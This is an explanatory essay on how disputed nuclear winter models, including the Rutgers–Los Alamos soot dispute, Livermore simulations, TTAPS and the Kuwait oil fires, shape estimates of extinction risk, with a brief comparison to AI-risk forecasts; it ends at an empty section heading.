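# How disputed models shape extinction estimates: nuclear winter and its lessons for AI risk forecasts

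## How does a disputed model become a probability of extinction?

Extinction risk is the probability that no humans survive some stretch of time. Existential risk also counts a permanent loss of humanity's prospects that leaves some people alive. Nobody can work out either by counting past cases, so estimates for nuclear war or advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on people's judgement, a chain of smaller estimates, or, in most published figures, both. Experts sharply dispute some links in those chains. One unusually well-documented dispute concerns nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight for years.

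In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of several dozen experts, published an assessment of 17 threats to human health up to 2100. It compared most of them by the healthy years of life that better policy could still save. Obesity ranked first, at about 23 billion years. The commission set two threats apart as having "extinction potential": the malicious use of AI, including to make new biological weapons, and "nuclear conflict with nuclear famine" (Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*).

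Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces the Commission's extinction odds to a 2022 forecasting tournament rather than a model of war, smoke or harvests. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions) for the odds of various catastrophes by 2100. The superforecasters gave a 0.4% chance of extinction through AI, and the AI specialists gave 3%. Both figures date from October 2022, before four years of very fast progress. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, recently gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade, which Anderson contrasts with the tournament figures.

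The extinction half of the nuclear entry depends almost entirely on famine, but its contribution is hard to quantify because famine enters the odds only through whatever each forecaster in 2022 happened to believe about it. *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the Commission described food shortages in every region of the world, including those far from the fighting. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) lists earlier proposed routes to extinction. In 1942 physicists worried that a bomb might set off a runaway reaction in atmospheric nitrogen, but their calculations ruled it out. The public then feared worldwide fallout, until researchers understood its limits better, and in the 1970s feared the loss of the ozone layer. Nuclear winter is the mechanism people have in mind now.

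### From war to famine

The nuclear chain has nine stages: war, detonations over cities, fires, soot, lofting, cooling, crop loss, famine and extinction. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review for the US Congress, sets out the physical steps in much this order.

A nuclear detonation gives off a pulse of heat that can ignite material kilometres away. Its blast wave wrecks buildings and starts more fires, though it can also blow flames out. If the fuel loading (the mass of burnable material per unit of ground area) is high enough and the weather is right, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, a mass fire whose rising column draws in air from all sides.

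The smoke contains black carbon, or soot, the light-absorbing particles that cause most of the cooling in nuclear winter models. Modellers measure it in teragrams (Tg), or millions of metric tons. Its height matters as much as its mass. Soot low in the atmosphere settles or washes out in rain within days or weeks, but it can stay for years in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. Modellers call the rise towards that layer lofting.

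Soot at that height reduces the sunlight that reaches the ground. Land cools quickly, the oceans cool more slowly, and harvests shrink. Whether a poor harvest becomes a famine depends on food stocks, trade and what governments do. Extinction would require far more than even a very large famine, because everyone would have to die. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament pointed out that a war between great powers would mainly affect the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live on the Arctic tundra or on isolated Pacific islands.

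### Multiplying along the chain

Some of these stages are events that either happen or don't. Each takes a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. Cut down to four steps, the calculation looks like this, with the upright bar standing for "given":

P(extinction) = P(war) × P(severe cooling | war) × P(global famine | severe cooling) × P(no survivors | global famine)

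Strictly, each term is conditional on everything before it. With invented values of 10%, 20%, 50% and 1%, the product is 0.01%, or one in ten thousand.

Other stages are amounts. The soot that ends up in the stratosphere is roughly:

soot = area burned × fuel loading × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned × share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere

Suppose fires cover 1,000 square kilometres with a fuel loading of 10 grams per square centimetre, which gives 100 Tg of fuel. These are round numbers for illustration and don't come from any model. If half of the fuel burns, 2% of the burned mass becomes soot and half of the soot reaches the stratosphere, the fires put 0.5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere.

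Raising each of the last four factors by 50%, to 15 grams, 75%, 3% and 75%, increases the answer about fivefold, to 2.5 Tg, because 1.5 to the fourth power is 5.06. None of the new values looks outlandish beside the old one. Dividing each of the original four values by 1.5 instead lowers the answer to 0.1 Tg. Two modellers can therefore get answers 25 times apart even if they never differ by much more than a factor of two on any single input.

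Four errors of a factor of 1.5 multiply to about five only if they all point the same way. If they are independent, some of them cancel, and the typical combined error is closer to a factor of 2.25 (1.5 raised to the square root of four). Assuming independence is risky, because fuel loading affects both how much soot a fire makes and how high the smoke climbs, so a mistake about it enters the product twice. A modeller who leans towards caution on one uncertain input may also do so on the next.

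To estimate the chance of famine, a forecaster has to assign a probability to each possible mass of soot, multiply it by the probability of famine at that mass, and add up the results. A single best guess for the soot isn't enough, because an unlikely but very large mass may account for most of the chance of famine.

The National Academies committee wrote that overall uncertainty "increases monotonically and accumulates over the entire assessment pathway". It ran no models of its own and did not estimate how much uncertainty accumulates. It judged the climate's response to be comparatively well understood, and the choice of targets, the fires, the ecosystems and the human response much less so.

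### Which link has the most influence

When factors are multiplied together, the effect of uncertainty in one factor depends on the ratio between the top and bottom of its range. For example, a range of 0.4 to 0.6 is about twice as wide as a range of 0.001 to 0.1. But moving from the bottom to the top of the first range raises the result by half, while doing the same in the second multiplies it by 100.

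Logarithms put the two factors on one scale, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. In powers of ten, the first factor adds a spread of 0.18 to the answer and the second adds 2. The factor with the widest plausible range on a logarithmic scale therefore has the most influence, and learning its true value would narrow the estimate most. This rule is less reliable where a step stops being proportional. For example, cooling may stop rising in proportion to soot, because extra soot may block little extra sunlight once the smoke is thick enough.

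The tournament's nuclear forecasts allow a rough check on where the spread in extinction estimates comes from. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophe, defined as nuclear weapons causing the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and about extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left. Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives the approximate chance of extinction given a catastrophe.

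| Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Experts in other fields | 8% | 0.19% | 2.4% |
| General existential-risk experts | 7.24% | 0.7% | 9.7% |

The nuclear experts and the experts in other fields gave the same median for catastrophe but differed almost threefold on extinction. The superforecasters and the nuclear experts differed by a factor of 7.4 on extinction. This gap combines a factor of 2 for the chance of a catastrophe and a factor of 3.7 for the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction. The second factor accounts for about two thirds of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The institute's staff suggested that nuclear winter might have divided the two groups more than the odds of a war breaking out. This fits the forecasters' written reasoning,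 in which one team called the severity of a nuclear winter "both very unclear and very important".

This ratio is only a rough guide, because just 13 nuclear experts answered and none of them forecast the ratio itself, which comes from dividing one median by another. Answers to the catastrophe question also already include some risk from nuclear winter, since many forecasters thought that killing a tenth of humanity would take either a huge attack on population centres or a severe nuclear winter.

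Estimates of the risk of nuclear war can also vary widely. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace? Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, a 2024 survey, 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The superforecasters put it at 1% and the experts at 5%. Nuclear weapons could kill that many people without any effect from soot, so the gap need not reflect disagreement about nuclear winter.

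*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describes a more extreme case. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate was 0.02% and the lowest 0.000000005%, a ratio of four million. Some of that spread may only reflect how bad people are at estimating such small probabilities, but it would still carry over into the product and outweigh the uncertainty from all the other factors.

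### Parameters, structural assumptions and cruxes

The ranges above are all for parameters, which are numbers that a model takes as input, such as the fuel loading. Nobody questioned the calculation's structural assumptions, which are choices about which steps the model contains and how they connect.

Structural assumptions are harder to spot. According to the National Academies committee, most current models of rising smoke cannot represent moisture, clouds and the removal of particles. A modeller who leaves out the rain that would wash soot from the plume has in effect multiplied the amount of soot by 1, when the true factor may be smaller. Nobody chose that factor or listed it as an input, so a sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see which ones change the output most, will not test it.

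The four-step formula itself assumes that there is only one path to extinction. If a war could also end humanity another way, such as by wrecking the institutions that would contain a later pandemic, that path has its own product of probabilities, which has to be added to the first. Someone who adds steps to one path but leaves out the others will get an estimate that is too low, however carefully they estimate each factor.

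A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's estimate or narrow a disagreement between people. A question can do the first without the second. The chance of a nuclear catastrophe matters a great deal to anyone's extinction estimate, but if two forecasters both put it at 8%, any difference between their extinction estimates must come from something else.

Whether a question is a crux also depends on the outcome being estimated, and published estimates differ on this more than their wording suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute listed its results alongside earlier figures that range from 0.005% to 1.58%, a 300-fold difference. Some of these are for extinction, such as the 1% that Sandberg and Bostrom reported in 2008 for all nuclear wars before 2100. Ord's 2020 estimate of 0.1% is for existential catastrophe by 2120. Definitions alone can't explain the gap between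 these two estimates, because Ord's is lower even though it covers a broader outcome and a longer period.

Scouras says that nuclear war is not an existential risk, meaning that it would not cause extinction. He accepts that such a war could kill billions and set civilisation back by centuries, and that famine might kill more people than blast and fallout. But he sees "no credible scenario" in which humans fail to survive and repopulate the earth. Because he puts the last factor so close to zero, no finding about soot could raise his extinction estimate much, even if it greatly changed the expected death toll. For someone who puts that factor at several per cent, as the nuclear experts' medians imply, the amount of soot matters to both the extinction estimate and the death toll. Two groups of modellers agree on what a given mass of soot in the stratosphere would do, but disagree on how much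 would get there.

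## What do the nuclear winter models disagree about?

Most of the recent argument about nuclear winter concerns a hypothetical war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs over the other's most crowded cities. Each bomb has a yield of 15 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb. Researchers at Rutgers University, the University of Colorado and the US National Center for Atmospheric Research expect the smoke to cool the world for a decade or more. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory expects a small effect that fades within about five years. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, compared the two positions and found that both groups used the same global climate model and started it in much the same way. They differed over the source term, which is the amount, composition and height of the smoke that modellers put into the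 climate model.

### Soot from a hundred fires

For a war with many fires, and some rain, the formula for soot needs two more factors:

soot in the stratosphere = number of fires × area of each fire × fuel loading × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned × share that survives rain × share lofted to the stratosphere

Toon and colleagues (2007), in *Consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, chose most of the values that the two camps have argued over since. They assumed that each fire covers 13 square kilometres, the area that burned at Hiroshima, and burns everything burnable inside it. They had little data on the fuel in South Asian cities, so they multiplied the number of people living in each fire zone by 11 metric tons of burnable material per person, a figure for developed countries. They assumed that the mass of soot is 1.6% of the mass of the fuel, and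 that rain inside the smoke column removes only a fifth of the smoke.

A hundred fires covering 1,300 square kilometres (1.3 × 10¹³ square centimetres) would hold 208 Tg of fuel at a fuel loading of 16 grams per square centimetre, the value used to calculate the heat of the Hiroshima fire. If 1.6% of that fuel became soot, the fires would produce 3.3 Tg of it. At a loading of 1 gram per square centimetre, the same fires would hold 13 Tg of fuel and produce 0.2 Tg of soot. A soot yield of 3% would raise the two results to 6.2 Tg and 0.4 Tg, and the larger would still be 16 times the smaller. None of these figures includes a separate deduction for rain, because the 1.6% comes from published totals for India and Pakistan that already exclude the soot rain removes.

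Toon and colleagues calculated even higher loadings for the actual targets, at 35 grams per square centimetre in India and 28 in Pakistan. Fifty fires in each country would produce 3.7 Tg and 2.9 Tg of soot respectively, or 6.6 Tg in total. The loadings are high mostly because the targets are crowded. At 11 tons of burnable material per person, about 32,000 people per square kilometre gives 35 grams per square centimetre. The researchers thought that people in developing countries might have only a third to a half as much burnable material around them, but they left that correction out of the country totals. Applying it reduces 6.6 Tg to between 2.2 and 3.3 Tg. They also compared carbon dioxide emissions per person, a cruder guide to how much material a country holds. Those figures imply a factor of 0.16 for India and 0.1 for Pakistan, which would reduce the total to 0.9 Tg.

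The method can also err in the other direction. It gives 12 grams of fuel per square centimetre for the most densely populated parts of American cities, where Larson and Small had estimated 63 in 1982. The 5 Tg that became the standard case for this war is a round number towards the upper end of a wide range. The paper described complete burning and light rain as upper limits. It still predicted that fuel and smoke would matter less to the outcome than the number and size of the weapons, but the debate since then has been mainly about fuel and smoke.

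### How the soot climbs

How high the smoke rises depends much more on the fire than on the bomb. The same authors estimate that a 15-kiloton explosion releases about 2.4 × 10¹³ joules of heat, while burning 16 grams of fuel per square centimetre over 13 square kilometres releases about 3 × 10¹⁶ joules over several hours, more than a thousand times as much. The heated air rises, and fresh air flows in along the ground to replace it.

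In a conflagration, wind drives the flames across the city, and the heat rises from a moving front. A firestorm stays in place, burns nearly all the fuel and sends its heat up a single column. Hess lists rough conditions for a firestorm, which American weapons analysts derived from the mass fires of the Second World War. At least 1.3 square kilometres must be burning, with half the buildings alight at once, at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre and a wind below 3.6 metres per second.

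Soot could reach the stratosphere even if the fire lifts it only part of the way. Toon and colleagues concluded that the smoke from a fire about 2 kilometres in radius would reach the upper troposphere, the top of the weather layer, but probably wouldn't break through it. Sunlight could then lift the soot higher, because soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which rises and takes the soot with it.

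Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, simulated this second stage with a NASA climate model. They placed 5 Tg of soot over the subcontinent at heights of roughly 9 to 13.5 kilometres, below the stratosphere, which begins there at 16 to 19 kilometres. In the model, the soot then climbed almost to the top of the stratosphere. Its mass took six years to fall to 37% of its starting value, compared with one year for particles from a typical large volcanic eruption. The world's average surface temperature fell by 1.25°C for several years and was still 0.5°C lower after a decade. Mills and colleagues simulated the same war in a different climate model in 2014, and Hess reports that 60–70% of their soot reached the stratosphere within a couple of weeks.

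The "share lofted" in the formula is therefore the share of soot that the fire lifts to about 9 kilometres or higher, multiplied by the share of that soot that sunlight then lifts into the stratosphere. The climate modellers calculated the second share, but for the first they assumed that the fire would lift to that height all of the soot that survived the rain.

Reviewers objected to this before the 2007 paper came out, and the journal published their objections with the replies in Robock, Oman and colleagues' *Interactive comment on "Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts"* (2007). M. MacCracken, who had worked on nuclear winter, called the 5 Tg case a stack of worst-case assumptions: large fuel loads, nearly everything burning in the intense phase, a high soot yield, little rain, and all the smoke reaching the upper troposphere. Robock, Oman and colleagues replied that researchers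 in the 1980s, including some with Pentagon funding, had used the same fuel loads and soot yields. They conceded more on smoke height, agreeing that "the vertical distribution of the smoke is not well known". An anonymous referee doubted that sunlight would lift soot through the very stable air of the stratosphere, and thought the paper "very speculative" without more tests. The later dispute has mostly been about the assumptions MacCracken listed.

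### The Los Alamos simulation

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) set out to calculate how high the soot would rise. The Los Alamos team linked a simulation of the fireball and fire to one of the global climate. According to Hess, they were reluctant to target a foreign city because they work at a weapons laboratory, so they used a suburb of Atlanta for which they had data on buildings and plants. In the simulation, they ignited 400,000 points within an area 10 kilometres square, and these merged into one mass fire with strong inward winds. They left out rubble, which would have smothered part of the fire, and regarded the result as a worst case. The simulation assumed dry, stable air and covered 40 minutes.

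Scaled up to the whole war, the fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, the vast majority of which never rose above about 12 kilometres. Most stayed below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78% within two months. Any effect on global surface temperature distinguishable from ordinary variation ended within five years, and none of the runs produced a nuclear winter.

The 3.7 Tg and 5 Tg figures are so close mostly by coincidence. Robock and two co-authors later calculated that the Atlanta suburb held 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre in the central 13 square kilometres and 0.91 across the whole simulated area. At 0.91 grams, a hundred areas of the full simulated size would hold 91 Tg of fuel, which at a soot yield of 1.6% would produce 1.5 Tg of soot even if all of it burned. The central areas alone would hold 1.8 Tg of fuel and produce only 0.03 Tg of soot at the same yield.

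The Los Alamos total is higher because the team did not model the chemistry of combustion and counted all the fuel that burned as soot, a yield about 60 times that in the 2007 estimate. The team acknowledged that this overcounts soot by a factor of 10 to 100. Correcting for it would cut the total from 3.7 Tg to between 0.04 and 0.37 Tg. The very high soot yield had largely offset a very low fuel loading, so comparing only the totals would suggest that the two camps disagreed about little except how high the soot rises.

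| | Rutgers and Colorado, 2007 | Los Alamos, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Area for each bomb | 13 km² | 100 km² simulated |
| Fuel loading | 28–35 g/cm² | 0.14 g/cm² in the central 13 km², 0.91 g/cm² overall |
| Share of the fuel that burns | All of it | Calculated for 40 minutes |
| Soot per unit of fuel burned | 1.6%, after rain in the smoke column | 100% |
| Starting height of the soot | Assumed, about 9–13.5 km | Calculated, mostly below 9 km |
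| Soot fed into the climate model | 5 Tg | 3.7 Tg |

In the most informative run in the Los Alamos paper, Reisner and colleagues skipped their own fire simulation and put 5 Tg of soot at 9 to 13 kilometres, as the other camp had assumed. The effects on temperature and rainfall resembled those in the earlier studies. The soot took 8.4 years to fall to 37% of its starting mass, compared with 4.2 years when they used the heights from their own simulated fires. The two camps therefore reach opposite conclusions because they start their climate models with different soot inputs.

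This agreement is weaker evidence about the climate than it may seem, because Mills and the Los Alamos team ran the same climate model. Similar inputs should give similar outputs whether or not the model is right. The NASA model of 2007 gives somewhat better support, since other people built it and it also showed strong cooling from 5 Tg.

### The 2019 exchange

In 2019 Alan Robock, Owen Toon and Charles Bardeen published a comment on the Los Alamos paper. *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (Reisner, Koo and colleagues, 2019) responds to criticisms that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, left out the heat from condensing moisture, and covered too short a period.

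Critics objected that a leafy suburb had too little fuel to support a firestorm. Both fuel loadings used for Atlanta were far below the firestorm threshold of 4 grams per square centimetre, and every Indian and Pakistani target in the earlier studies held more than ten times as much. The Los Alamos team responded with two more simulations. Hess reports that raising the loading from about 1 gram to 4 roughly doubled the soot, and that a loading of 72 grams, near the top of the range for South Asian targets, increased it about sixfold. The team attributed this to intense fires using up oxygen faster than fresh air can flow in, so that extra fuel adds less and less soot.

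In the formula, 72 times as much fuel makes 72 times as much soot. No choice of fuel loading will make soot level off in this formula as it does in the Los Alamos result, so the dispute is partly over a structural assumption. Anyone who accepts that result has to let the share of fuel that burns fall as the fuel loading rises.

Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues, including Toon and Bardeen, looked for the same oxygen shortage in their simulations for *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020). Without fresh air, oxygen near the ground would have fallen within half an hour to just below the 16% that a fire needs. But air flowed into the fire at up to 15 metres per second, and they concluded that oxygen would not limit the burning. Their fires had only 1.3 grams of fuel per square centimetre, though, so the simulations hardly test what would happen at 72 grams.

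The run with 72 grams also gives the critics a stronger case than the sixfold figure alone. If the multiple applies to the original total of 3.7 Tg, the run produced about 22 Tg of soot, more than four times the standard case. Dividing by the smallest overcount the team allowed, a factor of ten, leaves 2.2 Tg, and dividing by the largest leaves 0.2 Tg. Even with the oxygen limit, the conclusion that the climate would barely change depends on the soot yield and on the soot staying low in the atmosphere.

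The argument about wind depended on the surface wind speed in one simulation, which the two sides reported differently. A strong wind tilts the smoke column and can turn a would-be firestorm into a conflagration. Reisner and colleagues gave their surface wind as 2.4 metres per second, under the firestorm limit of 3.6. Redfern and colleagues described the same simulation as having surface winds of 6 metres per second. Wind usually strengthens with height, so the two figures may refer to different levels. If 2.4 is right for the air near the ground, the complaint that the wind was too strong for a firestorm is much weaker.

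The Los Alamos team conceded more on moisture. Water vapour in a rising plume condenses into droplets and later freezes, and both changes release latent heat, which keeps the plume warm and rising. Over a very large fire, this can produce a thunderstorm called a pyrocumulonimbus. Such storms are too dangerous to observe fully from inside, according to *High-resolution simulations unravel intensification mechanisms of pyrocumulonimbus clouds* (2025), so researchers have relied on models to understand them. The Los Alamos simulation had dry air and no such cloud. The team agreed that the question needed more research, but pointed out that clouds also make rain, which might wash out more than the 20% of soot that Mills and colleagues had allowed for.

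The critics also thought 40 minutes was far too short, since the great wartime city fires burned for hours. Reisner and colleagues answered that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere comes off early. As Hess summarises their argument, paper and other fine fuels burn quickly, and their heat makes the air above more stable, so smoke from furniture and other slow-burning material rises less easily later. The argument is coherent, but it comes from a simulation with little fuel and no latent heat, and more fuel and latent heat might keep a smoke column strong for hours.

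The underlying question in all four complaints was what kind of fire a bomb would start. The Los Alamos team accepted that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because so many of the buildings are concrete. They expected the blast to bring down many of these buildings and the rubble to cut off the air, leaving the centre to smoulder inside a ring of flames. Hess adds that Reisner's simulations of a 100-kiloton bomb over Los Angeles or Chicago had not produced a firestorm either.

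Robock and his co-authors argued that until the Los Alamos model has produced a firestorm under conditions where one should occur, nobody can tell whether a missing firestorm reflects a fact about cities or a limitation of the model. The objection seems right, and the model's failure to produce firestorms over Los Angeles and Chicago doesn't answer it. But the critics' own case also has a gap, because it assumes a firestorm at every target, and the point about concrete rubble challenges that assumption.

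### Can a dry plume reach the stratosphere?

Some of the argument about latent heat is simple arithmetic. A plume of dry air cools by about 10°C for every kilometre it rises, because it expands as the pressure drops. The surrounding air is typically about 6°C cooler with each kilometre of height. A plume that starts warmer than its surroundings therefore loses about 4°C of that difference per kilometre, and it stops rising when the two temperatures are equal. To rise from 1 kilometre to the bottom of the tropical stratosphere, at around 15 kilometres, a dry plume must start 14 × 4 = 56°C warmer than the air around it.

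This requirement assumes that the plume doesn't mix with the surrounding air as it rises. Real plumes are turbulent and draw in cooler air, which dilutes narrow plumes more than wide ones. Mixing raises the requirement to only about 66°C above a fire 10 kilometres in radius, but it can reach 300°C above a fire 1 kilometre in radius. Simulated firestorms heat the air at a height of 1 kilometre by only about 20 to 30°C. Enlarging the fire doesn't meet the requirement either, because beyond a certain size a wider fire produces a cooler plume at that height.

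Water vapour releases heat as it condenses, so a moist plume cools more slowly as it rises. In a simulation of a fire about as large and as hot as the Los Alamos one, soot rises to about 5 kilometres in dry air and to 12 kilometres, where the simulated stratosphere begins, at 70% relative humidity. Humidity a little above 50% is enough for the soot to reach the stratosphere, and the plume behaves much like a dry one only at 20% or less.

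These results make it hard to justify assuming dry air in a worst case. They are weaker evidence of how much soot would stay aloft, because the simulated soot cannot form droplets or fall out with the rain. The heat of the fire is also an input to the simulations, so they can't show whether a city would burn that intensely.

Redfern and colleagues simulated fires and tracked the smoke to measure how much the local weather matters. Each fire had a radius of 2 kilometres, which made its area almost the same as the 13 square kilometres at Hiroshima, and burned for an hour and a half. The stratosphere in the simulations began at an altitude of 12 kilometres.

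| Weather | Smoke above 9 km | Smoke above 12 km |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, wind 0.5 m/s | 15.0% | 1.3% |
| Dry, wind 2.5 m/s | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Dry, wind 5 m/s | 1.6% | 0.01% |
| Dry, wind 7.5 m/s | 0.01% | 0% |
| 25% humidity, wind 2.5 m/s | 7.2% | 0.1% |
| 50% humidity, wind 2.5 m/s | 14.8% | 1.0% |
| 75% humidity, wind 2.5 m/s | 30.8% | 6.9% |

In dry air, raising the wind speed from 0.5 to 5 metres per second cut the share of smoke above 9 kilometres from 15% to under 2%. Humidity of 75% more than tripled that share compared with dry air at the same wind speed, and multiplied the share above 12 kilometres by about 33. Air at 25% humidity lifted slightly less smoke than dry air, because it produced enough rain to pull some smoke back down but not enough extra heat to make up for it. Wind mattered less in fires 4 kilometres in radius, but moisture still had a large effect, with 19.8% of the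 smoke above 9 kilometres at 75% humidity and 3.0% in dry air.

The table supports the critics' complaint about moisture, but even its most favourable row is far from the 2007 assumption that all the surviving soot starts in the upper troposphere. At 75% humidity, more than two thirds of the smoke was still below 9 kilometres when the run ended. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2007 estimate, because the simulated fires had no more fuel than a heavily logged forest floor, burned most of it in minutes and never became firestorms. The simulations also left out the way sunlight later heats smoke and lifts it higher. They are therefore better evidence about which weather conditions matter than about how much soot a burning city would send up.

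### Fuel burned and the chance of a firestorm

*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) comes closest to reconciling the two positions. It is from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which also designs American nuclear weapons. Wagman and colleagues simulated individual smoke plumes with a weather model that included moisture, then passed the soot to a different climate model from the one the other two camps had shared. When they assumed that 1 gram of fuel burned per square centimetre, the soot stayed in the weather layer, soon disappeared, and had no effect on the average global climate. At 16 grams, with 100 simultaneous fires that resembled historical firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. ZME Science reported a global temperature drop of 1 to 1.5°C, in line with the 2007 result.

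The Livermore team could thus get something like either camp's answer by changing the amount of fuel burned. Moisture also mattered, because the soot collected at about 8 kilometres instead of 15 when they switched off latent heat. These results are probably the strongest support for the view that the Los Alamos result reflects the suburb and the dry air more than cities in general.

The models also disagree about what happens once the soot is in the stratosphere. The Livermore team found that the soot would affect incoming sunlight for about four years, while earlier simulations had given 8 to 15. The team also described the size of the cooling as very uncertain, because it depends on what else is in the smoke and on how the model represents the particles. The gap in duration, perhaps a factor of two to four, is much smaller than the disagreement over the source term, but it could matter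 a good deal for estimating how long food stocks would have to last.

Livermore's input was the amount of fuel that burns, which is the fuel loading multiplied by the share that burns. A survey showing 16 grams of burnable material per square centimetre in Karachi would not settle the disagreement, because Los Alamos argues that rubble and limited oxygen would keep much of it from burning properly. The Livermore team showed what would follow if a bomb started a firestorm but, as a commenter on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* pointed out, did not examine how often that would happen.

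The formula multiplies the soot from one fire by 100, which assumes that all the cities burn alike, but firestorms may form in some cities and not in others. If only 20 of the 100 fires became firestorms, each with 16 grams of fuel per square centimetre and a soot yield of 1.6%, those 20 would produce about 0.7 Tg of soot, compared with 3.3 Tg if all 100 did. Hess cites an estimate by Reisner that a significant climatic effect would require attacks of this kind on at least 50 to 100 cities, so the number of firestorms could decide the outcome even if each one were as bad as the critics fear.

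However, the fires would probably be correlated across cities. If concrete rubble stops firestorms from forming, it should do so in most of the target cities, and if it doesn't, most of them may burn. Someone might put the chance of widespread firestorms at 30%, and expect 3.3 Tg of soot if they form and almost none if they don't. That person would correctly calculate an average of about 1 Tg, but wouldn't expect that amount in either case.

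## Why has the evidence not settled the nuclear winter dispute?

The argument over smoke is much older than the India–Pakistan scenario. In *Nuclear winter*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) modelled wars between the United States and the Soviet Union in which smoke and dust cut daylight to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25°C. Researchers usually call the paper TTAPS, after its five authors' initials; the S is for the astronomer Carl Sagan.

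### The forecasts of 1983 and 1991

In the main TTAPS scenario, 5,000 megatons of nuclear explosions produced about 225 Tg of smoke, roughly 30% of it black carbon. The middle of the continents cooled by about 35°C, before a correction for heat from the oceans. Two years after the TTAPS paper, the US National Research Council estimated the cooling at 10 to 20°C (National Academies). *Nuclear winter theorists pull back* (Browne, 1990) reported that the TTAPS team had lowered its own estimate by 1990.

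Critics still hold this retreat against the theory. It does suggest that the first calculation overstated the cold, but the correction came from other models, and nobody had tested either set against a burning city. The main change in the 1980s was to the calculated effect of the smoke on the climate, which the two camps now largely agree about. The correction had little to do with the amount of smoke. The 1985 study's central estimate was 180 Tg, a fifth below the TTAPS figure, for a somewhat larger war. Its full range was 20 to 650 Tg, and differences in the size of the war explain only a small part of that, so the amount of smoke was already uncertain by a factor of more than ten.

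The expected duration, by contrast, has grown from three or four weeks of thick smoke in the TTAPS calculations to years of soot in the stratosphere in recent models.

In January 1991 Sagan made a testable forecast. Iraq had threatened to burn Kuwait's oil wells, and he warned in the Los Angeles Times article *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991) that the smoke might cover South Asia and perhaps 20 to 40% of the Northern Hemisphere. He expected droughts and summer frosts that could destroy the rice crop. He wrote that he could not be certain, but thought the danger likely enough to affect both sides' war plans. On television he was less cautious, and compared the fires to the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which caused crop failures in Europe and North America.

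Other forecasters expected much smaller effects, as Zimmer (1992) recounts. Richard Small, an atmospheric scientist at a California think tank, predicted that most of the smoke would rise only about 3 kilometres. British and German teams predicted local cooling and a normal monsoon, which is close to what happened.

In 1991, Iraqi forces in Kuwait set fire to 610 oil wells, storage tanks and refineries. Two research aircraft flew through the smoke that May and June, and Hobbs and Radke describe the flights in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (1992). The smoke absorbed more than three quarters of the sunlight over parts of the Gulf, but the crews never found it above 6 kilometres, well below the stratosphere, which begins there at about 13 kilometres. *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) reports Hobbs's conclusion that the smoke neither warmed nor cooled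 the globe, but adds that this does not make the nuclear winter theory wrong.

Sagan's forecast for the Kuwaiti oil fires was wrong about how high the smoke would rise, which is also the weak point of the 2007 model. But the error is probably weak evidence about firestorms. Hobbs and Radke estimated that the Kuwaiti fires burned 4.6 million barrels of oil a day. At about 6 billion joules a barrel, this releases 2.8 × 10¹⁶ joules, close to the 3 × 10¹⁶ joules that modellers give for the whole Hiroshima fire. Hiroshima released its heat within hours from 13 square kilometres, while the Kuwaiti oil took a day to release as much, from hundreds of separate fires across several oil fields.

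The flights are more useful as a check on soot yield. Nuclear winter modellers had assumed that burning oil turns 3 to 10% of its mass into soot, with an average of 6%. Hobbs and Radke measured 0.3 to 0.6% in the combined plumes, and 1.6% and 2.8% over two burning pools of oil, which they thought were more like the oil fires of a nuclear war. Oil supplied about 34% of the soot in the earlier calculations, so lowering its yield from 6% to 2.2%, the average of the two pool measurements, would cut the total by about a fifth. This is small compared with the sixteenfold gap between fuel loadings of 1 and 16 grams per square centimetre.

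The smoke particles took up water readily in damp air, which is harder to reconcile with the models. Modellers had expected oily soot to repel water and 75 to 90% of it to escape the rain. Hobbs and Radke thought that clouds and rain would have removed the particles within days. They attributed the water uptake partly to the unusual chemistry of these fires, so soot from a city might last longer, but nobody has measured whether it would.

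### Cities that burned

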